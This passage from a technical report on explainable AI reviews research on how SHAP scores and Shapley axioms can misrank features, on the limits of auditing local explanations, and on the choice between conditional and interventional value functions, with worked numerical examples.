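Some recent studies find more agreement. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) ranked database columns by their importance to neural networks. When the networks predicted numbers, most methods agreed closely, especially when the study compared more of the top columns. Two of the methods often agreed perfectly, but both estimate the same Shapley values, so neither independently confirms the other.

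*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German Credit and found similar patterns for several features, including the size and length of the loan. It treats this as evidence that the patterns are not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that they are correct. That seems right, although the evidence is weaker because two of the three tools are based on Shapley values.

Developers can also increase agreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanation tools one of the goals of training. This may be useful if it produces a model that is easier to approximate, but the agreement is then partly the developer's choice, so an outsider should not count it as independent confirmation.

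### What an auditor can verify

A model's owner can manipulate explanations to make the model look better than it is. An outsider could check for this by testing the explanations against the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data such a test needs.

Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. The auditor cannot look inside the model or choose the cases. An explanation of case $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ there. For an Anchors rule, the region contains everyone who meets the rule's conditions, and $g_x$ gives them all the same prediction. The explanation's error is

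$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big]$$

The auditor sets a limit $\gamma$ on this error and has to estimate what share of explanations reach or exceed it.

To test a rule, the auditor needs other people who meet its conditions. If one applicant in 100 meets them, a sample of 10,000 decisions contains about 100 such people. If only one in a million does, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody except the applicant who received the explanation, and the auditor couldn't tell if the bank had invented the rule.

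Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of the population in any explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an audit needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With fewer cases, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not avoid this requirement, because they constructed models for which a handful of cases per region provide no information. They also gave a method that succeeds with about $1/\epsilon_2^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2)$ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the allowed inaccuracies in the error limit and in the estimated share.

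The region an explanation covers can become tiny when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two spheres in a second class. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has an error of at least one sixth or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, $3^{1-d}$ is less than one in a billion.

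Auditors can still check some explanations despite these results. A rule such as "credit score of 649 or lower" covers many applicants, and the researchers accept that auditors can check Anchors rules on tables with few features. The results also depend heavily on barring auditors from choosing cases. An auditor who could submit a few hundred realistic applications that all meet a rule's conditions could estimate the rule's error, however rare such applicants are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model.

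The theorem does not cover SHAP. SHAP scores do not come with a region or a local classifier, so the auditor has no stated prediction about other applicants to test.

An outsider may learn little even from an honest explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers the set of models that an outsider thinks possible and that make the observed prediction. It calls an explanation informative if keeping only the models that share the explanation makes this set less complex, meaning that its models can fit random labels less well. By this definition, SHAP scores and anchors are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the tree is known to be shallow.

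The definition is demanding because it covers what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. The same problem arises for an applicant who cares only about small changes to one application. The model $x^3 - x$ has a slope of −1 at zero, but without a limit on how sharply the model can bend, the applicant cannot infer how far from zero that slope holds.

Günther and colleagues therefore doubt that such explanations, in their current form, are adequate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for all cases in a region around the one being explained. An auditor could test that guarantee from a sample of decisions only if the region were large enough to contain other applicants.

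## Do Shapley scores rank features by their importance to a prediction?

An auditor can test an Anchors rule on other applicants but can't test a SHAP score that way, because the score applies only to the applicant it was computed for. The main reason to trust the score is the formula it is based on, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for one instance and its average output.

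### The formula

Suppose we learn the features of an instance one at a time, in random order. A *value function* $w$ assigns a worth to every set of features. If we already know the features in $S$ when feature $i$ arrives, the worth changes by $w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\big)$$

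Here $F$ is the set of all $m$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. Those features can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the ones after $i$ in $(m-|S|-1)!$ orders, and there are $m!$ orders in total. In every order the changes add up to $w(F) - w(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values do too.

A *SHAP score* is the Shapley value for one particular value function, the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have the instance's values:

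$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big]$$

The expected output is the model's average output when we know no features, and its output for the instance when we know all of them. A positive score means learning the feature's value raises the expected output on average. The calculations below treat all inputs as equally likely, as the critics do. Other distributions and value functions give different scores.

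### A score of zero for the feature that decides the output

A model with two binary features is enough to cause trouble. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, discuss a family of models that includes this one:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is (1,1), with output 1. The average of all four outputs is 3/4. If we know only that $x_1 = 1$, the expected output is 1. If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, it is the average of 3/2 and 1, which is 5/4. With two features there are just two orders of arrival:

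| Order | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | 1/4 |

Holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, whatever $x_2$ is. Feature 1 is therefore the only abductive explanation, and feature 2 is irrelevant. Yet feature 2 gets the whole score and feature 1 gets 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) repeats the usual reading that "a value of 0 indicates no contribution".

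The mistake can be as large as we like. If we replace the first two outputs with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, feature 1 still scores 0 and feature 2 scores $\alpha$. The table above is the case $\alpha = 1/4$.

### An irrelevant feature in first place

The four-feature model from the start of the report, which outputs 1 when $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of the other features are 1, comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0, and feature 4 is irrelevant. To find its score, we only need to know how many of the first three features have arrived before it:

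| Features already known, out of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected output before learning $x_4 = 1$ | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4 is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to the output minus the average output, which is −3/16. The other three features play identical roles, so they share the remaining −23/64 equally, and each scores −23/192, or about −0.12. If we rank the features by absolute score, feature 4 comes first even though it is irrelevant.

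### Exact scores and estimates

These scores are exact, so approximation error cannot be the cause. For most large models, though, nobody can compute exact scores. The formula uses the worth of every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. The worth of a set is an average over every input that matches the instance on those features. Theorists have shown that exact computation is intractable in general.

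A computer can calculate exact Shapley scores quickly for binary decision trees. A tree's output is the sum of its leaves' contributions, and each leaf's contribution depends only on the conditions along one path, so the computer can work out the scores for each leaf and add them up. In 2021, Marcelo Arenas and colleagues published a fast exact algorithm for a wider class of logical circuits that includes these trees. For other models, the SHAP tool usually estimates the scores from a sample of feature sets and inputs.

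In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used the exact algorithm to check SHAP. They trained decision trees on six small datasets with binary features and compared SHAP's ranking with the exact one for 3,200 instances. The two rankings were identical for only 3.53% of instances, and in about 70%, SHAP put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. A complete ranking is hard to match, since ten features form 45 pairs, and a user who only wants the top feature may not notice most of these errors. Still, an estimated ranking can differ a good deal from the exact one even for a tiny model.

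Huang and Marques-Silva found that exact Shapley scores often gave some importance to features that belonged to no abductive explanation.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a conflict. For the circuits covered by the fast SHAP algorithm, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in every case. If SHAP scores were zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, the fast algorithm would also test relevance quickly. So if that belief is right, some circuits must have a relevant feature with a score of zero or an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. The argument does not work when restricted to decision trees, because relevance can be tested quickly for them.

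### From small tables to smooth models

The first failures came from a computer search through all functions of three or four binary features, which did not show whether larger models could have the same problem. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that they could by constructing failures with any number of features above a small minimum.

One of their constructions can be read as a bank's approval rule. The bank approves existing customers who have an income, but requires new customers to have both an income and a guarantor. It therefore refuses an existing customer who has neither. The missing income alone guarantees the refusal, so being an existing customer is irrelevant. But existing customers are more likely to be approved, so learning that the applicant is one raises the expected output. That feature gets a SHAP score of 1/12, compared with −1/24 for the missing guarantor and −5/12 for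 the missing income.

The same thing happens with any two approval rules when one is strictly harder to satisfy than the other. A feature that puts the applicant under the easier rule gets a positive score, even if the applicant fails both rules and the feature is irrelevant. This gives at least $2^{2^{n-1}} - n - 3$ functions of $n$ features in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. This bound grows quickly with $n$ but is a tiny share of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. With four features, the bound guarantees 249 functions out of 65,536, while the search found 65,320.

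*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that Shapley scores can also misrank features in models with more than two classes. In one example, the output is class 3 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it is class 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and class 4 when $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1,1), feature 1 alone determines the class but scores 0, while feature 2 scores 1/2.

This example has a weakness, because the calculation treats the class labels as quantities. If we swap the numbers of classes 0 and 4, the scores become 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for feature 2, so the relevant feature now ranks first. When the classes are animal species, the numbering is arbitrary and an average of class numbers is meaningless. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such examples could look artificial for this reason.

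They therefore turned to regression models, whose outputs are real quantities such as prices. To define relevance here, they chose a tolerance and treated two outputs as the same if they differed by no more than that amount. The four-row table is a regression model, but its output jumps between values, whereas the outputs of many practical models change gradually. A model is *Lipschitz-continuous* if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Létoffé and colleagues constructed such a model with two features that can take any value from 0 to 2. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, yet at (1,1) feature 1 again scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. They also showed that the same problem occurs in models that are differentiable as many times as one likes.

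Using a smooth model doesn't prevent this problem, because the scores depend on the model only through its averages. Any two-feature model with the averages 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1 gets the same scores as the model in the four-row table.

### How often the scores fail

The complete search covered all 65,536 functions of four binary features, with 16 instances each, or 1,048,576 instances in total. Huang and Marques-Silva report the share of functions with at least one failure and the total number of failures. Since one instance may account for several failures, we can use that total to calculate only an upper limit on the share of instances affected.

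| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Instances affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.5% |

Most functions have a misleading ranking for at least one instance, but at least nine out of ten instances have none. The four-feature model is unusually bad because its irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one. The search found a little over 1,500 instances, roughly one in 700, in which every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one.

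A list of all possible functions is also a poor guide to the models people use, since most of these functions follow no pattern that anyone would want to predict. The critics therefore tested models from other sources as well, and counted the instances in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one:

| Models | Instances tested | Share with a misleading ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Published tree for diagnosing meningitis | 768 | 19.7% |
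| Textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe | 486 | 16.9% |
| Decision diagrams for five datasets | 66 to 200 each | 11.5% to 33.3% |
| Trees trained on six binary datasets | 64 to 1,024 each | 3.1% to 59.4% |

These failures are too common to dismiss as curiosities. The tests on the two published trees gave equal weight to every possible combination of feature values, so the failure rates for real patients or real fruit could be higher or lower.

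A misleading ranking also does more harm when the mistakes are near the top, because they can then mislead someone who reads only the first few scores. The tree for the mux6 dataset has the highest rate in the table, 59.4%, but irrelevant features never displaced relevant ones from its top two places. The tree for the xd6 dataset has a similar rate, 56.3%, and there an irrelevant feature reached the top three in 45.7% of instances. In 25.8% of instances, most of the top three were irrelevant.

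### Does an irrelevant feature have to score zero?

All these counts depend on the assumption that an irrelevant feature is unimportant. The example of the existing bank customer gives a reason to doubt this. Even though the missing income made refusal certain, being an existing customer still seems to have counted in the applicant's favour, which is what a positive score expresses.

The meningitis tree contains a similar case. It outputs 1 for every patient with petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. One patient without petechiae also gets the output 1, because the patient's age combined with either the absence of vomiting or the place of residence guarantees it. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, since adding them would not change the output. But its Shapley score is −0.14, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and residence. The score is negative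 because petechiae would guarantee the output 1, so learning that the patient has none lowers the expected output. This is useful to a doctor who wants to know which findings pointed away from the model's conclusion.

We can defend the score of feature 4 in the four-feature model in the same way. It is positive because learning $x_4 = 1$ doubles the expected output. The other three features have negative scores because they push the output towards 0. If we rank the features by how strongly they support the actual output of 0, features 1, 2 and 3 come first and feature 4 comes last, which agrees with the logical analysis. Feature 4 comes first only if we ignore the signs, as the critics do in their comparisons.

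Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They argue that a positive score would tempt people to think that feature 4 could help change the output from 0 to 1, when no minimal change involves it. They are right that changing $x_4$ achieves nothing, but its current value makes the output easier to change. At (1,1,1,1), changing one of the first three features is enough to produce a 1, while at (1,1,1,0) it takes two changes.

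Even in a linear model, a relevant feature can get a SHAP score of zero, which breaks the critics' rule. Suppose a model predicts a person's spending by multiplying income by a positive number and adding other terms. For someone with exactly average income, the SHAP score for income is zero, because learning their income doesn't change the expected output. Income is still relevant, since changing it would change the prediction. The zero makes sense as a measure of how this person differs from the average, but it is a poor guide to what the prediction depends on.

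*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi et al., 2023) connects Shapley scores to conditional independence tests, which statisticians use to check whether a feature tells us anything more about an outcome once we know certain other features. Teneggi and colleagues proved that, for models with two classes, the changes averaged in a Shapley value give upper and lower bounds on the expected p-values of such tests. This result could support careful statistical claims about importance, but it doesn't show which features guarantee a prediction.

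The zero for feature 1 in the four-row example is harder to defend. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 in one order and lowers it by 1/4 in the other, and the score is zero only because these changes cancel. Reading the zero as "no contribution" is therefore wrong even for someone who cares about expected outputs and not about guarantees.

In a model that outputs only 0 or 1, a relevant feature can have a SHAP score of zero only if its positive and negative contributions cancel. If a feature is relevant, some set of features that includes it guarantees the output, but no longer does once the feature is removed. Adding the feature back changes the expected output, moving it all the way to 0 or 1, so the score can be zero only if other changes offset this one. A zero score for a relevant feature is rarer than a nonzero score for an irrelevant one, but it is stronger evidence against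 SHAP scores as a measure of importance.

### The critics' replies

Huang and Marques-Silva reject the suggestion that SHAP scores and relevance are just two different measures of importance. Their main new argument uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually as little as possible, to change a model's prediction. They measure the size of an alteration by the number of features it changes. They prove that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant, so changing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

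The proof is short because a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction is a contrastive explanation, as defined earlier in this report. The result is therefore not an independent test of SHAP scores, but it gives irrelevance a practical meaning. A declined applicant looking for something to change should ignore irrelevant features, but a large SHAP score might direct the applicant to one.

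Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva say that their examples disprove this if "influence" has its ordinary meaning, though they grant that the earlier work never defined the word. The formula guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features we know. Feature 4 does change it, so the counterexample refutes the informal claim but is consistent with the formula.

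Some of the objections they answer were comments on their earlier papers. One objection is that the scores might be adequate under a different definition of explanation, such as one that counts only the smallest sufficient sets. That change would not help, because a feature that appears in no minimal sufficient set cannot appear in a smallest one. Another objection is that the counterexamples are too simple to matter in practice. They reply that a single counterexample refutes a theory, and that anyone who disagrees should identify the types of model for which the scores provably never mislead. They describe identifying those types as an open problem.

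NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the original SHAP paper, did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva say this in the paper and recommend reading the public reviews and discussion.

Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it cannot rank one relevant feature above another. A ranking requires additional information, such as how many abductive explanations contain each feature. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure of this kind that gives more weight to shorter explanations, but a prediction can have exponentially many explanations to list.

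### The defence from SHAP's record

Other researchers defend SHAP by pointing to its practical results. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledged in 2025 that studies had found limitations in SHAP but credited it with "demonstrated effectiveness" and with contributing to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business.

He and Shaposhnik were themselves extending SHAP. Technion's *Explaining Model Behavior Across Space and Time*, which announces a talk on their work, describes a generalisation that explains why a model gives two observations different values, and reports a proof that the method gives correct answers for linear models. In a linear model with independent features, learning a feature changes the expected output by the same amount in every order, so there is nothing to cancel. The counterexamples all involve features that interact,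 which the proof does not cover.

Létoffé and colleagues answer that a method's popularity does not show that it is rigorous, and they call on researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that build on SHAP. They also doubt that expert checks of the scores are enough, because experts can easily misjudge a complex model.

The critics are right that citation counts measure use, not accuracy. But whether a publication needs reassessment depends on how it used the scores. If a biologist used SHAP to pick out a gene and an experiment then confirmed the gene's role, the finding would stand even if the score were wrong. A study that presents the SHAP ranking itself as the finding doesn't have that experimental support.

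## Do the Shapley axioms single out one correct attribution?

Apart from SHAP's practical record, one argument for trusting it is a theorem by Shapley. He proved that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies a short list of conditions, called axioms. People often cite this result as proof that SHAP scores are the one fair way to divide a prediction among its features.

### The axioms and the theorem

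As before, $w(S)$ is the worth of a set of features $S$, $F$ is the set of all features and $\phi_i(w)$ is the score of feature $i$. The axioms apply to every value function $w$:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to $w(F) - w(\emptyset)$.
- *Symmetry*: if $w(S \cup \{i\}) = w(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ that contains neither feature, then $i$ and $j$ get the same score.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the worth of any set scores zero.
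- *Additivity*: $\phi_i(w + w') = \phi_i(w) + \phi_i(w')$.

To see why only one formula works, suppose that feature 1 alone is worth 2, feature 2 alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 7. We can split this value function into three parts: 2 from feature 1, 1 from feature 2, and 4 that appears only when we know both. By the null player axiom and efficiency, feature 1 gets the 2 and feature 2 gets the 1. By symmetry, they share the 4 equally. Additivity lets us add up the parts, so feature 1 must score 4 and feature 2 must score 3. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which splits any value function in the same way.

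Other ways of averaging a feature's contributions violate at least one of the Shapley axioms. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that they keep additivity and the null player axiom but in general lose efficiency and symmetry. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives equal weight to every set of the other features. If a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature gets a Banzhaf value of 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unattributed.

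Lundberg and Lee's theorem for SHAP uses different conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set of features in one model as in another, its score in the first model must be at least as high. They claimed that this made symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The model is $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature is independently 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the input to explain is (1,1,1). A rule that always adds the features in numerical order gives them scores of 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. This rule meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but the Shapley value gives each feature 0.333. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a form of symmetry restored as a condition, so the mistake does not affect the SHAP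 formula itself.

### One model, two games

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. In a business, the value of a team could be the money it would earn on its own. A subset of a model's inputs has no such obvious value, because the model cannot run with the other inputs missing, so the analyst has to decide what to substitute for them.

There are two common ways to do this. The *conditional* treatment, which the formal definition of SHAP uses, fills the boxes with values from records that match the known features. The *interventional* treatment fills them from randomly chosen records, whether or not these fit the known features:

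$$w_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(v_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random record, $v_S$ contains the instance's values for the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of all other features.

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a form records whether an applicant's monthly salary is above 2,500 ($x_1$) and whether the yearly salary is above 30,000 ($x_2$). The two answers always agree, and half of all applicants answer yes to both. The model is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the yearly figure. For an applicant who answers yes, the worths are:

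| Known features | Interventional worth | Conditional worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional game, only feature 1 changes the worth, so it scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 0. In the conditional game, whichever feature is added first raises the worth by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so both features score 1/4.

Both answers satisfy all four axioms. The scores add up to 1/2 in each case. Feature 2 is a null player in the interventional game, so it must get zero there. In the conditional game the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores. Janzing and colleagues explain that the null player axiom applies to features that never change the worth of a set, and a feature can change the worth even if the model never uses it.

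Now suppose the bank switches to a model that reads only $x_2$. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. The conditional scores stay at 1/4 each, while the interventional scores become 0 and 1/2. Someone who wants to know which input the model reads needs the interventional scores, but those scores can differ between models that make identical decisions about real applicants.

When features are independent, the two treatments give the same scores. The features are independent in Huang and Marques-Silva's examples where irrelevant features outrank relevant ones, so switching treatments would not fix those rankings.

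### The many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi describe several other versions in use and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They want axioms that hold for the model, since users care about the model, not a value function. Under the conditional treatment, the axioms do not hold for the model. Their linear model in a study of diabetes patients used only three of ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional scores.

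When measurements are so precise that no other patient in the data shares any of a patient's values, any one feature identifies that patient's record. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all features the same score, whatever the model does. Analysts can count similar values as matches, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

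Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with their values from one fixed comparison input. They proved that, for a given comparison input, only this method satisfies a list of axioms about the model. The list has to be longer than Shapley's because, when features can take continuous values, many methods satisfy the original four axioms restated for models. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the input (5,1) and the comparison input (0,0), Baseline Shapley gives the two features scores of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36.

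Sundararajan and Najmi single out Baseline Shapley by adding the requirement that raising a feature cannot lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. They single out Integrated Gradients by instead requiring scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the comparison values are zero. Both requirements sound reasonable, so the choice between the methods depends on which requirement the analyst cares about more.

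The analyst must also choose the comparison input. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For example, if the comparison applicant is the same age as the declined applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

The interventional treatment requires a similar choice of *reference distribution*, the set of records that supply the missing values. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the reference average. If the coefficient for income is positive, an applicant who earns 40,000 gets a positive score for income when the reference average is 30,000 and a negative one when it is 50,000. The first average might come from all applicants and the second from approved applicants only.

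### Which treatment of missing features is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional treatment on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real circumstances from the values someone enters into the model. In real life, monthly and yearly salary rise together, but we can enter a new yearly salary without changing the monthly one. To measure an input's effect on the output, we should set that input and leave the others with their usual joint distribution, as the interventional treatment does. The argument requires no theory of how the features affect each other in the world, because we already know that a program's inputs cause its output.

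On this view, the SHAP software was better than the theory behind it. Lundberg and Lee defined the scores with conditional expectations, found these hard to compute, and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the software with more accurate conditional estimates. Their experiments add little to the argument, because they tested both kinds of score on linear models and took the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional score.

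Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. The conditional treatment requires a separate probability distribution for every set of known features, and its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both an income and a guarantor, and that half of applicants have an income and half, independently, have a guarantor. For an applicant with both, each feature scores 3/8. If the bank adds a second column that repeats the guarantor answer, income rises to 5/12 and each guarantor column gets 1/6. The guarantor's total falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although no decision has changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature if only one of them includes a column that duplicates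 it.

When a feature causes another, one proposed remedy gives the credit to the cause. This abandons the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on what the analyst already believes about causes.

The interventional treatment avoids these problems but runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model in which one feature is the product of two others. If the features are a room's length, width and area, the tool will combine a length of 3 metres and a width of 4 metres with another room's area of 50 square metres. The training data contained no such room, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP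 generates, so the explanations look fair.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each treatment suits a different purpose. In their first experiment, they replaced loan applicants' top-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was predictable because in their linear model the interventional score equals the change that the test measures.

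Their second experiment, which is more informative, used data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But interventional scores did about as well when applied to a linear model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

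Conditional scores can also reveal hidden proxies. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts death within five years, but conditional scores still gave it credit because it was correlated with features in the model. An auditor might want to see this for a sensitive feature such as ethnicity.

Researchers have not settled the choice between the two treatments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a source of controversy, and lists several supporters of each treatment as supporters of the other.

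### Why should scores be additive?

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify for explanations. If a firm runs two separate projects, it makes sense to add a worker's shares from each to get their share of the total. The same reasoning works for a random forest, whose output is the average of its trees' outputs. But few people think of a neural network as a sum of smaller models that each need explaining. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than symmetry and the null player axiom.

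Without additivity, the remaining axioms allow other rules. One such rule gives null players zero and divides the total equally among the other features. For the model $10x_1 + x_2$, with independent features that both average zero, this rule gives each feature 5.5 at (1,1), while the Shapley value gives 10 and 1. The Shapley value is clearly more useful here, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for models of this kind.

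For other models, they argue, the Shapley value can be as uninformative as equal division. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, the expected output is zero until we know all of them. Every feature then gets the same score, even if one value is 1,000 and another is 0.001. This makes some sense, because replacing any one feature with its average would make the output zero, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rank the features.

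*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) criticizes linearity, which is additivity plus a rule for scaling, for giving too many different games the same scores. For example, one model might output 1 if all three features are 1 and 0 otherwise, while another outputs their average. At (1,1,1), with zeros for missing features, every feature scores 1/3 in both models. But changing one feature to 0 lowers the first output by 1 and the second by only 1/3. Linearity is not the only cause, because a game with three features assigns a worth to each of seven nonempty sets, and any continuous rule that turns those seven numbers into three scores must give some different games the same scores.

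*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that, for a model with several outputs, the axioms also require a separate attribution for each output. If a model predicts several diseases, for example, the feature scores for one disease cannot depend on the model's output for another.

### Other starting points

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, use a different list of axioms that leaves out additivity. Their rule averages what a feature adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives last, then divides any surplus or shortfall equally among the features that had an effect in at least one of those positions. With 30 features, the rule needs 62 worths instead of more than a billion. For models with at least four features, the paper proves that no other rule satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and three further conditions, one of which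 limits how many worths a rule may use.

On housing data, ESENSC's results closely matched exact SHAP scores, but the two rules can differ. In the model $x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$ at (1,1,1,1), with missing features set to zero, feature 4 adds exactly 1 whatever the others are, so its Shapley value is 1. ESENSC gives it 0.875 and gives each of the others 0.375, compared with their Shapley values of 1/3. Each rule has a uniqueness theorem that takes the value function as given. Hiraki and colleagues simply adopt the interventional value function.

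Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, keep linearity but drop efficiency and the requirement that features score zero if they don't affect the model's output. They start with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Once we decide how to score the features of every such model, linearity and a continuity condition determine the scores for any continuous model, because we can approximate that model by combining many small boxes.

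In the simplest version of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ at (1,1), the scores are 1 and 1/2, even though the model ignores the second feature. The 1/2 is the model's average output, so a reader has to subtract it before treating the scores as effects. Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that choosing an attribution in their framework means choosing how to weight the possible inputs. Analysts therefore still have to decide what to assume about the other features.

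Sarpong and Commey respond to this freedom with a ten-item reporting checklist. Researchers who follow it state the reference distribution, the value function and which axioms the method satisfies under those choices. Sarpong and Commey argue that "the Shapley value of feature $i$" is not well defined unless the value function is specified. In the salary example, a report that the yearly figure scored 1/4 would mislead anyone who assumed the score was interventional. For tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional scores by default and also discussing conditional scores when some columns are closely related.

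### What the axioms guarantee

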